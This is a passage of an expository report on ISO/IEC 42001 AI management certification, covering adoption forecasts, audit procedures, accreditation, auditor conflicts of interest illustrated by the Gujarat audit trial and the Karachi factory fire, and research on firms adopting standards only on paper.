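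Anyone can look up an individual certificate in the IAF CertSearch database. UNIDO's *Elevating Quality Infrastructure for Sustainable Development* reports that it holds 2.7 million certificates from 2,364 certification bodies, including certificates that are no longer valid. A bank can use it to check a supplier, but looking up one firm at a time does not produce a world total.

The best-known holders are large technology companies. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. Bologa says the certificate gives nervous corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined the company's AI management. At least some of these certificates cover only parts of the company's AI operations. The list doesn't show what a typical holder looks like, because certificates at famous companies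 attract more attention than those at little-known firms.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a better guide to where AI certificates are likely to concentrate, because similar customers ask for both. Information technology was its largest sector in 2024, well ahead of the transport and communications sector and the health sector. Finance was not in the top five. The sector figures are patchy, though. The five largest sectors account for only about 8,000 of the 97,000 certificates, presumably because many certification bodies did not record a sector.

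### Why early counts cannot show how far the standard will spread

Forecasters often describe the spread of a new practice with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Growth is slow at first, speeds up, then levels off as the practice runs out of new adopters:

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

N(t) is the number of certificates at time t, and exp is the exponential function. K is the ceiling at which growth stops. The growth rate r sets how steeply the curve climbs, and t0 is the date when N(t) reaches half of K.

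The ceiling, K, matters most, but it is also the hardest of the three numbers to estimate early on. If K is 10,000 worldwide, ISO/IEC 42001 will remain a specialist credential for technology companies. If it is 500,000, the standard could reach a good share of the firms that use AI for important decisions.

The table shows three curves with very different ceilings. The counts are invented, but the same thing happens with any new standard.

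| | K = 10,000 | K = 50,000 | K = 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate r, per year | 0.710 | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Halfway point t0, in years | 6.5 | 8.9 | 12.3 |
| Certificates in year 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 201 | 200 | 200 |
| Year 2 | 401 | 401 | 401 |
| Year 5 | 2,600 | 3,070 | 3,210 |
| Year 10 | 9,200 | 34,000 | 86,300 |

After three annual counts, the curves differ by a single certificate. By year 10, the highest is more than nine times the lowest.

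The ceiling has almost no effect on growth while the number of certificates is far below it. On a logistic curve, the count N grows at a proportional rate of r × (1 - N/K), where r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. With 400 certificates, the factor (1 - N/K) is 0.96 if the ceiling is 10,000 and 0.9992 if it is 500,000. To tell these ceilings apart, a forecaster would have to measure growth to within a few percent, using a survey whose count of ISO 9001 certificates once fell by a third because one country did not report.

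ISO/IEC 42001 has only one annual count in the survey so far, and a curve with three unknowns needs at least three.

Even a dozen years of certification data can produce a misleading forecast. ISO 14001 had nearly 40,000 certificates in 2001, about 129,000 in 2006 and just over 220,000 in 2009. A logistic curve fitted to those points levels off at roughly 470,000. The actual count was 739,000 in 2025 and still rising. China accounted for more than half of the total in 2024.

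Some standards do not follow the logistic curve. Certificates for ISO 45001, the workplace safety standard, rose from about 12,000 in 2018 to 39,000 in 2019 and 190,000 in 2020, according to CQI's *2020 ISO Survey of Management System Standards reveals 17% increase in certifications*. The count tripled in the first year and grew almost fivefold in the second, whereas the growth rate on a logistic curve can only fall. Many of the certified firms already held certificates to an older British standard and had a deadline for switching.

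Something similar could happen with AI if a few large banks or governments began to demand ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The ceiling on certifications would rise, and nobody could have predicted that from earlier counts. It could also fall if European customers cared only about EN 18286, the standard that supports the EU's AI Act. Bologa expects companies to adopt both standards, but thinks small vendors may struggle with the cost.

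### Who the pressure misses

A forecast of the total number of certified firms would give little information about which firms get certified. If most of the pressure to get certified comes from foreign customers and investors, it will reach the firms that deal with them and miss many others.

Certification could easily fail to reach the Nairobi lender. It lends only to Kenyans, so it would lose no export orders however unfair its model was. Its applicants are very unlikely to ask about ISO certification before they apply for a loan. Its competitors are in the same position, so it has no certified rival to imitate.

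Foreign investment could change this. Berliner and Prakash found that pressure to certify came through investment as well as trade, so a Dutch fund that bought a stake in the lender might ask for a certificate. But the fund would be protecting its own interests, and it might accept a certificate that covers only the chatbot.

A Kenyan company that sells AI services to Europe is much more likely to be certified than one that sells only in Kenya, although the exporter may do less harm at home. Other Kenyans might still benefit if certification spread from exporters to local firms, as Corbett's account suggests it could.

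Small firms are less likely to get certified even when they export, because much of the cost does not depend on size. Berliner and Prakash cite estimates of $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility for setting up and auditing an ISO 14001 system. These figures are more than 20 years old and concern a different standard, so they are only a rough guide to the price of an AI certificate. At $25,000, certification would cost a ten-person startup $2,500 per employee and a thousand-person company $25 per employee.

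Italian figures fit this pattern. *Accredia*, an Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor news report on the national accreditation body's annual review, gives average revenues of €3.6 million for certified companies and €0.2 million for the rest. Certification may have helped some companies grow, but it can hardly explain an eighteenfold difference. Larger firms can afford the audits and are more likely to have customers who ask for them. If only larger firms could afford to meet an AI standard, the AI of Kenya's many startups would go unchecked.

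Government agencies have the least reason to get certified. A welfare office that uses AI to decide who gets a benefit has no export market and no competitors, and claimants cannot take their case to a different office. Nobody can demand a certificate from an agency, though agencies can demand them from their suppliers. Peru had to use a decree to bring the standard into its ministries, and even the decree does not require certification.

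One exception is the Saudi Standards, Metrology and Quality Organization, which uses AI to help validate data in its laboratories and holds a certificate from BSI. But a standards body has an unusual reason to hold a certificate, because it promotes standards. A police force that uses facial recognition has no such reason, and an error in its system could lead to a wrongful arrest.

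## How certification works and how far a certificate can be trusted

Suppose the Dutch fund buys a stake in the Nairobi lender and insists on a certificate that covers the credit-scoring model. The fund cannot judge the lender's AI management from Amsterdam, so it relies on the auditors. Whether that is wise depends on how much the auditors see and whether they report it.

### From application to renewal

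ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules that certification bodies follow when they certify management systems. The rules are the same for quality, security and AI, so the lender goes through much the same steps as a helmet factory would. Preparing for certification typically takes six to 12 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How ISO 42001 Strengthens AI Cybersecurity and Data Privacy*.

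The lender first asks a few certification bodies for quotes. Each body calculates the audit time from the activities and AI systems the certificate should cover and the number of people who work on them. It measures this time in auditor days, each equal to one day of one auditor's work. For ISO 9001, a company with 100 employees starts at seven auditor days, and the certification body can cut that by up to 30% if the work is simple. The AI standard has its own calculation method, but audits of ordinary firms under either standard last days rather than months.

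The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mostly read documents, such as the lender's scope, risk criteria and Statement of Applicability, and decide whether the lender is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they visit the lender, interview staff and compare its records with the commitments in its documents.

They cannot read everything, so they take samples. Suppose the lender's rules require loan officers to give a reason whenever they overrule the model, and that they fail to do so in 5% of cases. If an auditor picks n cases at random and a share p of all cases is faulty, the chance of missing the problem entirely is:

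P(miss) = (1 - p)^n

If 5% of cases are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 20 contains no faulty cases is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The auditor would need to sample 59 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty case. Real samples may do worse, because auditors do not always choose cases at random and the lender knows when they are coming.

The auditors then classify any nonconformities. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system works, for example if nobody ever assessed the impact of the credit-scoring model. A single late internal audit would normally be minor. Before the lender can get a certificate, it must fix any major nonconformity and the auditors must verify the fix. For a minor one, the lender only needs an acceptable plan to fix it. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

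The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and carry out a broader audit before renewal. Under the ISO 9001 rules, a surveillance audit takes about a third as long as the first audit and a renewal audit about two-thirds. The lender would therefore get about 12 days of auditing in its first three years. A lender that retrains its model every few months could use several versions between visits. The lender has to tell the certification body about significant changes, and the certification body can visit at short notice after a complaint, but both checks depend on someone reporting the change or problem.

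### The rules for AI auditors

In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for bodies that certify organisations to the AI standard (ISO, 2025). Auditors need a university-level education, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. They also need 24 hours of audit training and recent experience of auditing other management systems.

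One year is not much for someone who has to question a company's data scientists. The rules partly make up for this by setting requirements for the team as a whole. Together, its members must understand impact assessment, bias, the client's technology and all 38 controls in Annex A. They must also be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed.

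Several other rules in ISO/IEC 42006 protect the auditors' independence and access:

- A certification body may not advise its clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits. It may point out room for improvement but not recommend a specific solution.
- It may not outsource the certification work to another company, though it can use individual outside auditors and experts.
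- A client must say before the audit whether it wants to withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body cannot audit the system properly without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access.
- The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability behind it, and state that it does not authorise the client to label its products, processes or services.

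The last rule should help the Dutch fund, which can ask for that version of the Statement and check which controls the lender left out. It is less useful to a loan applicant, who is unlikely to see either document.

The rule on withheld material leaves the certification body to decide whether it needs the lender's raw loan data. If it insists on seeing the data, it may lose the lender's business to a competitor that doesn't.

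### Accreditation and mutual recognition

An accreditation body checks that a certification body follows these rules by reviewing its procedures and client files and sending assessors to watch its auditors at work. UKAS, the British accreditation body, observed audits in the UK, the United States, China and India when it piloted accreditation for the AI standard. Assessors can see whether an auditor asks sensible questions, but they do not repeat the audit.

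Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, so that a customer in London can accept a certificate from a certification body with Dutch accreditation. Until recently, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran these arrangements for certification bodies, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran them for laboratories and inspection. According to ANAB's *The Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, the two voted in 2019 to form a single organisation and set it up in 2024.

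That organisation, Global ACI, began full operations on 1 January 2026. Its single recognition arrangement covers what the two earlier ones did (IAF, 2026). The merger should not affect anyone's certificate. SAC, the Singaporean accreditation body, told its clients that existing accreditations remained valid, and UKAS described the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere".

This principle helps a Kenyan exporter, but it makes every certificate depend on the weakest accreditation body in the arrangement. The fund in Amsterdam has not seen the lender's records, so it has to trust the auditor who visited the lender and saw them. It also has to trust the accreditation body that checked the auditor's employer and the foreign colleagues who evaluated that body, and they have not seen the records either.

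Accreditation bodies also have a financial conflict, because the certification bodies they assess pay them, and large certification bodies can choose where to get accredited. By March 2026, the certification body BSI held American, British and Dutch accreditations for the AI standard (BSI, 2026). Many governments limit competition by recognising a single national accreditation body, but a multinational certification body can still apply abroad.

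### What early and unaccredited certificates are worth

Certification to the AI standard began well before accreditation. BSI has offered it since January 2024, weeks after ISO and IEC published the standard. ANAB, an American accreditation body, opened its programme the same month, and ANSI, the American standards institute, later reported that 15 certification bodies had applied. Schellman, an American audit firm, was the first to succeed, announcing its accreditation on 24 September 2024 (Schellman, 2024). Its accreditation appears to be the first anywhere, although an earlier one in a country such as China could have attracted less notice.

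Other accreditation bodies followed. The Dutch body accredited DNV, a Norwegian certification body, and Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) announced an Italian accreditation in July 2026. So for at least part of 2024, firms were buying certificates from auditors that no accreditation body had approved for the AI standard.

Some of those certificates later became accredited. A-LIGN, another American audit firm, issued its first AI certificate to the video company Synthesia in September 2024. When ANAB later accredited A-LIGN, the firm announced that Synthesia and its other existing clients would now have accredited certificates. An early certificate may therefore still be sound, but the fund should check whether accreditation now covers it.

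Even the first accredited certificates were issued before the rules for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, were final. Auditors worked from a draft until July 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Mark Thirlwell, a BSI director, told the magazine that the market for AI audits could become "the wild west", with everyone claiming to be able to certify. BSI sells accredited certificates and gains from such warnings, but his concern is reasonable, because in most countries nothing stops a consultant from selling a self-designed certificate with "ISO/IEC 42001" on it.

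A certificate without accreditation might reflect careful work, but the buyer has no independent evidence that it does and no accreditation body to complain to if the audit was a sham. The Dutch fund should give it little more weight than a reference from a consultant the lender hired.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Even with accreditation, the lender chooses and pays its auditor, and can switch to another at renewal. An auditor who finds many faults makes work for the client and may lose the next contract to a more lenient auditor, who may also win business from other firms that want an easy audit.

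Competition on price makes this worse. If three certification bodies offer what looks like the same certificate, the lender has little reason to pay for the most thorough audit. A certification body can bid lower by planning fewer days, within the rules on audit time, or by sending less experienced staff.

A study of factory audits suggests that these pressures affect what auditors report. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team included someone who had audited the factory before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

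The study compared existing audits, so some of the difference may come from the factories themselves. For example, a supplier that pays for its own audit might be better prepared. But this would not easily explain why training and earlier visits also mattered. For the lender, the results suggest that the fund should pay for the audit and that the same auditor should not return every year.

Few AI auditors have much experience yet, and ISO and IEC effectively acknowledged this with a transition rule. The leader of an audit team should normally have taken part in three audits against the AI standard, but until the end of 2027, three information security audits are enough. A security auditor can check who has access to a lender's loan data, but may not notice that the lender tested its model on the wrong group of applicants.

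The shortage is likely to be worse in poorer countries. Many have no accreditation body of their own, and several in southern Africa share one. Kenya has one, but an accreditation body also needs assessors who know enough about AI to judge the auditors. The best-publicised accreditations for the AI standard have come from American, British, Dutch and Italian bodies.

African firms can instead hire a certification body with foreign accreditation. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), a press release issued in Johannesburg, promoted BSI's British and Dutch accreditations to South African readers. Such a body's audit may be good, but it probably costs a small Kenyan firm more than a local one, and the accreditation body that should catch a careless auditor is thousands of kilometres away.

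UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, took a more favourable view of certification in its 2012 survey of ISO 9001 in developing Asian economies. Buyers were generally satisfied with their certified suppliers, and the suppliers thought the investment worthwhile. But someone who buys bicycle parts from a certified supplier can inspect the parts and change supplier if they break, so the buyer's satisfaction is some evidence about the parts and much weaker evidence that the auditors were strict. Loan applicants rejected by an AI model don't have even that check, because they cannot inspect the model.

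### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how factories got their environmental audits.

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat had needed an annual audit by a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. The system had safeguards, but plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average (just under $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

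The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years:

| | Ordinary audits | Audits in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | The auditors did not expect any | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
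| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the ordinary system. They found about 44% of readings above the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 16%. 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

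The pattern of errors suggests that auditors invented readings, rather than that their equipment was poor. For particles in chimney smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. The auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Some plants were much cleaner than the auditors reported, probably because it was cheaper to write down an acceptable number than to take a measurement.

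The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution where the trial's rules applied, so better auditors joining the trial cannot explain the drop.

This suggests that competence rules like ISO/IEC 42006 may not be enough. Gujarat already required audit teams to have degrees in relevant subjects and to renew their approval every two years. It limited each team to 15 plants a year and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors caught cheating could lose their licence. The auditors knew how to measure pollution, and did it more honestly once a lenient report no longer helped them win business.

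About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the trial was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the ordinary system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the second group account for part of the gap. Without the most extreme readings, it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

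The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many still exceeded the limit. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants polluting at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of its actions against plants just above the limit. Honest reports reduced pollution mainly at plants that had reason to fear a serious penalty.

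The trial tested the changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began in the second year, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not assign it at random. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who did the re-checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

The Gujarat results should be applied to AI with caution, for two reasons. First, pollution can be measured against a legal limit, whereas much of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is a matter of judgement. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether the lender's impact assessment is good enough, so a re-check would not always expose a false report. Second, the Gujarat auditors sent their reports to a regulator that could shut a plant down. But the conflict of interest is the same, and the greater room for judgement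 probably makes leniency easier to hide.

### A certified factory in Karachi

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate for SA8000, a private standard for working conditions, including health and safety.

The certificate came from a system with the same layers as AI certification. The American organisation Social Accountability International owned the standard, and its sister organisation SAAS accredited the certification bodies. One of these, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate. Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012) confirmed the date as 20 August and announced that SAAS was investigating.

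According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, RINA subcontracted the audit to RI&CA, a local company that SAAS had not accredited, instead of visiting the factory itself. Two inspectors went to the factory and found that it met international standards in nine areas (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012, *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*, New York Times).

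Clean Clothes Campaign is a labour rights group that campaigned for the victims, but its account of the building draws on an official report. The factory had no fire alarms, and two exits on the second floor were permanently locked. Its owners had illegally added a wooden mezzanine, which burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Bars on the windows trapped many people inside.

RINA maintained that the factory complied with the standard when the auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions changed afterwards. The factory could have locked an exit in that time, but it is harder to believe that the mezzanine and the lack of alarms were new. If conditions did change that quickly, the certificate was of little use even three weeks after it was issued.

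Workers' accounts suggest another possibility, that the factory deceived its auditors. One worker told Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. Survivors also said that managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied about their working conditions. An auditor who announces a visit, follows the managers around and interviews workers on the premises can easily miss such deception.

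The factory had passed other audits too. Its main known customer, the German retailer KiK, was the one company with the power to demand changes. KiK had used a third party to audit the factory four times, until no fire safety findings were left. In its statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK says it placed orders in good faith because of those audits and the certificate.

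The cause of the fire was long disputed. In Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012*, a local industrialist blamed sabotage, while a labour campaigner blamed the factory's violations. A Karachi court convicted two men of arson in 2020. Even if arson started the fire, workers still needed alarms and open exits to survive it.

In 2018, victims' families and campaign groups complained about RINA to Italy's National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD, RINA took part in mediation but refused to sign the resulting terms. The office could only make recommendations. In *Italy* (2020), it asked RINA to make a humanitarian gesture without admitting liability and to check more carefully in high-risk countries. RINA also refused to let the office publish the mediator's report.

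ISO/IEC 42006 would now forbid a certification body from handing an AI audit to another company as RINA did. Social Accountability International responded by banning subcontracting in Pakistan. Neither rule stops a client from staging what auditors see, and a software company can do this more easily than a factory because much of the evidence in an AI audit is documents.

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI agents to collect evidence and write reports so that clients could meet computer security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 in days rather than months. It claimed more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries. Inc. magazine reported a fraud accusation against the company in 2026. According to Development Corporate, Delve denied producing audit reports and said it supplied templates to independent, accredited auditors.

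Even if the accusation against Delve is false, its business model raises a problem. When software can write a plausible risk assessment in minutes, an auditor learns very little from the fact that one exists. The auditor of the Nairobi lender would learn more by asking the manager who signed the assessment to explain the 15-point limit, or by checking the computer logs for signs that anyone ran the tests the assessment describes.

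### Repairs that do not need an AI regulator

The Gujarat trial supports independent assignment of auditors, fixed fees from a common fund, surprise re-checks and bonuses for accuracy. The researchers think these work best together. A higher fee alone might just become profit for a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for a real audit.

The Dutch fund could make some of these changes itself by choosing and paying the certification body and receiving the full audit report as well as the certificate. The auditor would then have a reason to please the fund instead of the lender. A single investor cannot assign auditors at random, but a group of development banks that lend across East Africa could do so from a shared list of approved certification bodies.

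A financial regulator such as the Central Bank of Kenya could go further, if its powers allow, by collecting an audit fee from every licensed digital lender and using the money to pay auditors it assigns. It would not need many AI specialists of its own, because it could hire a university to repeat one audit in five. Independent engineering colleges did the re-checks in Gujarat.

Accreditation bodies can already access client files and suspend certification bodies. They could also repeat a random sample of audits unannounced and publish how often each certification body had missed something serious, so that buyers could tell strict auditors from lenient ones. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat's ordinary market. But an accreditation body that did this alone might lose certification bodies to a more relaxed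 competitor, so Global ACI would have to require it. In Kenya, KEBS is less suited to the job because it sells certification itself.

Money need not be the main obstacle. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant, including cleanup, and produced about $7,300 in benefits. Participation is harder to secure. A plant in Gujarat that refused an audit risked closure, but a lender that dislikes its assigned auditor can give up its certificate unless the fund or the central bank requires one.

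The re-checks also need something to measure. In Gujarat, engineers could return to the same chimney and compare their reading with the auditor's. In Nairobi, an analyst could recalculate the approval rates for men and women from a sample of loan applications and compare them with the figures in the audit report. Whoever pays for the audit would have to require those figures in the contract, because the standard does not require them.

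## When certified organisations do not follow the standard

Auditors would spend about 12 days on the Nairobi lender over three years. On every other working day, its staff could ignore the procedures in the AI management system. When an organisation holds the certificate and the paperwork but does not change its daily practice, scholars call it ceremonial adoption, symbolic adoption or decoupling.

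Ceremonial adoption is different from using the freedom that ISO/IEC 42001 allows. A lender that checks its approval rates every quarter, as it promised, is following the standard even if it then accepts the 12-point gap. It would not be following the standard if it fabricated all four checks in the week before the audit, although the fabricated records may well be neater than real ones.

### Where the idea comes from

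The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the theory in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that many organisations have similar departments, plans and procedures because outsiders expect them, even when these do little for the work. A school with a recognised curriculum and qualified teachers looks like a proper school, which helps it attract money and pupils whether or not the children learn more.

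Procedures that satisfy outsiders can get in the way of the work. An organisation that drops them loses support, but following them to the letter takes time and money. Meyer and Rowan argued that many organisations avoid this choice by keeping the procedures on paper and letting staff carry on as before. Managers then have a reason to discourage close inspection, because it would reveal that the work doesn't match the procedures.

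Meyer and Rowan expected inspection to become ceremonial too, even though it should make a certified standard harder to fake. An auditor who mostly reads documents is examining what the firm produced for outsiders.

Ferron Vilchez (2016) points out that firms can adopt ISO 14001 symbolically, as well as adopting it in practice or rejecting it. Counting certificates therefore does not distinguish symbolic adopters from firms that follow the standard.

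### Inside certified firms

Olivier Boiral, a management researcher in Quebec, interviewed almost 50 people about ISO 9000. He met them outside their workplaces, hoping to hear something other than the official view. Many were critical, and support for the standard was often superficial. He distinguished "ceremonial integrators" from "dissidents" and from "quality enthusiasts", whose views were closer to the success stories that managers tend to tell. Boiral and Roy (2007), in *ISO 9000*, later sorted firms into four types by their motives for getting certified, and called one type "ritual integrators".

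In a study of nine Canadian organisations with ISO 14001 certificates, Boiral also found that adoption tended to be ceremonial. Interviews like these are good for finding out how people get round a standard, but they cannot show how common this is. People who agree to talk about ISO outside work may also have more complaints than their colleagues.

Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, asked why some certified firms in China followed their standard more closely than others. They compared each firm's level of compliance with what its customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored it, and what penalties it expected from them, and found that all three mattered. The firms had much the same certificate but chose how far to comply, largely according to what their customers would notice and punish.

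A certificate may predict good practice only where the firm implements the standard well. Aravind and Christmann tested this in 2011 by comparing the environmental performance of facilities with and without ISO 14001. They found no significant difference overall, but certified facilities that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones, while those that had implemented it poorly did not. Ferron Vilchez explains that the poor implementers were those that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their environmental management systems.

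Both kinds of facility hold certificates that look the same, and a buyer cannot easily find out how much effort each put into its management system after the auditors left.

### Hospitals and the alarm sticker

The largest of these studies, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and recorded 938 data breaches. It counted how many of ten security technologies, such as encryption, firewalls and fingerprint scanners, each hospital used.

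Emily Block, one of the researchers, compared security software to home alarms in the University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018). Some homeowners buy an alarm for the window sticker and never switch it on. A hospital can similarly buy security software without training staff to use it or connecting it to its other systems.

The researchers could not directly observe which hospitals had done this. They used a statistical model that looked for two groups with different patterns of breaches over time, and estimated the probability that each hospital belonged to either group. Among the hospitals they called symbolic adopters, those with more security technologies had a rising risk of a breach. Among those they called substantive adopters, the risk was roughly flat after the first year.

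The predicted gap between the groups was not statistically significant in 2005. It reached 1.5 percentage points in 2006 and almost 38 by 2013. But only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals, about 2%, had a breach in 2013, so either the symbolic group was very small or the model's estimate of the gap was far too high.

The method is also partly circular, because if researchers identify symbolic adopters by their breaches, they can expect to find more breaches among them. Angst and colleagues partly addressed this by predicting in advance which kinds of hospitals would be symbolic adopters, and they were right on six of seven characteristics. Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit and faith-based, to belong to smaller health systems, and to use fewer innovative technologies. Teaching hospitals, which the researchers had expected to be symbolic adopters, were more often substantive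 ones.

These characteristics could affect breaches for other reasons, such as a shortage of skilled staff, so the study is only moderate evidence of ceremonial adoption. It is still useful for comparing standards with law, because American law already required hospitals to have a basic level of security. Organisations can comply with a statute just for show too, particularly when inspectors check whether an organisation has bought something rather than whether anyone uses it.

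### What predicts real use

The most practical finding, from China, is that firms comply more when customers check. The Dutch fund that invests in the Nairobi lender could ask for approval rates by sex every quarter and state in the contract what happens if the lender stops checking them. If the fund files the certificate and asks nothing more, the lender has little reason to follow the standard.

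Frequent inspection also seems to help. Angst and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Levin, which found that American hospitals that an accreditation body actively inspected were more likely to use their quality management programmes in earnest. They also cite research suggesting that prominent organisations adopt practices more seriously because regulators and journalists watch them. The well-known technology companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates may therefore be a poor guide to how an obscure lender would behave.

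How early an organisation adopts a standard also matters, though the evidence is less clear. In 1997, James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell found that American hospitals that adopted quality management early tended to adapt it to their own needs, while later ones copied the usual form because other hospitals had it. But some researchers have treated late adoption as a sign that adoption is symbolic, which assumes part of what they need to prove.

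ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old, so most current holders are early adopters. If early adopters follow the standard more closely than later ones, studies of these firms will make it look more effective than it will be once banks and ministries start demanding the certificate from everyone. They may not, though, because a technology company might get certified early mainly for the publicity.

Firms also find it easier to follow a standard that fits their existing routines. A lender whose analysts already test every new model can add a comparison of its results for men and women in an afternoon. A lender that bought its model from a supplier and has no analysts would have to hire someone or pay the supplier to do it. Outside pressure can push both lenders to get certified, but it does not equip the one without analysts to run the tests.

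### When faking pays

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these conditions work together. Suppose a certificate is worth V = 100 to any firm that holds it, because customers pay more or investors lend at lower rates. Actually implementing the standard costs a careful firm 60, since it already does much of the work, and a careless firm 140. Either firm can produce just the paperwork for c = 30.

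A firm that fakes gets caught with probability p. It then gets no value from the certificate and loses a further L = 50, for example through a damaged reputation. Its expected gain is:

(1 - p)V - pL - c = V - c - p(V + L) = 70 - 150p

A firm that stays out of the scheme gets 0, so faking is better than staying out when p is below (V - c)/(V + L), or about 0.47. The careful firm gains 40 from real implementation, so it prefers to fake when 70 - 150p is more than 40, which means p is below 0.2. The careless firm would lose 40 by implementing the standard, so it never does.

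| Chance of getting caught | Expected gain from faking | What the careful firm does | What the careless firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | Fakes | Fakes |
| 0.3 | 25 | Implements | Fakes |
| 0.6 | -20 | Implements | Stays out |

If p is below 0.2, every certified firm is faking. A buyer can infer that a certified firm was willing to spend 30 on paperwork, but nothing about its practice. Even a firm willing to do the work has a reason not to.

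Between 0.2 and about 0.47, some certificates are real, but both kinds of firm apply. The buyer learns something only because some fakers have already lost their certificates. If a share q of firms is careful, the share of remaining certificates that are real is:

q / (q + (1 - q)(1 - p))

If half of all firms are careful and p is 0.3, 59% of certified firms are careful. The buyer would have guessed 50% without any certificates, so audits and accreditation have added nine percentage points. If only a fifth of all firms are careful, the share among certified firms is 26%.

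Above 0.47, careless firms stay out and a buyer can trust the certificate. Auditors only have to catch enough fakers that faking is not worth the risk.

In the model, putting more pressure on firms to get certified can also encourage faking. Suppose a large public tender raises the value of a certificate from 100 to 130. Careful firms become more willing to implement the standard. Careless firms would still lose 10 by implementing it, but faking is now worthwhile for them unless p is above 0.56, up from 0.47. A government that requires certificates without improving the audits could therefore fill its list of suppliers with firms that fake compliance. Careless firms would have reason to implement the standard only if the certificate were worth more than 140 and faking were risky enough.

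Higher penalties lower the chance of getting caught, p, that is needed to keep careless firms out. If the loss L rose from 50 to 250, a p of 0.2 would be enough. But a firm that loses its certificate today may be able to apply to another certification body, in which case L could be close to zero and p would have to reach 0.7.

This example fixes the certificate's value, V, but in practice V would depend on what buyers believe. Suppose they discover that many certificates are fake, and V falls to 50 while p stays at 0.3. The careful firm would now lose 10 by implementing the standard, and the other firm would lose 10 on average by faking it. Both stay out of the scheme, so faking has lowered the certificate's value enough to drive out the careful firm too.

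Nobody knows these values for ISO/IEC 42001, and p is especially hard to estimate because undetected fakers are never counted. The Gujarat trial shows that p can be low even where auditors take physical measurements.

### Is AI easier to fake than quality or pollution?

A firm can mislead an auditor without forging anything, because AI systems change. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) criticise risk assessments that give an AI system one fixed score even though retraining and new data can alter how it behaves. The Nairobi lender could test its model honestly in January, retrain it in March and June, and in September show the auditor the January results, which would no longer describe the model that is turning people down.

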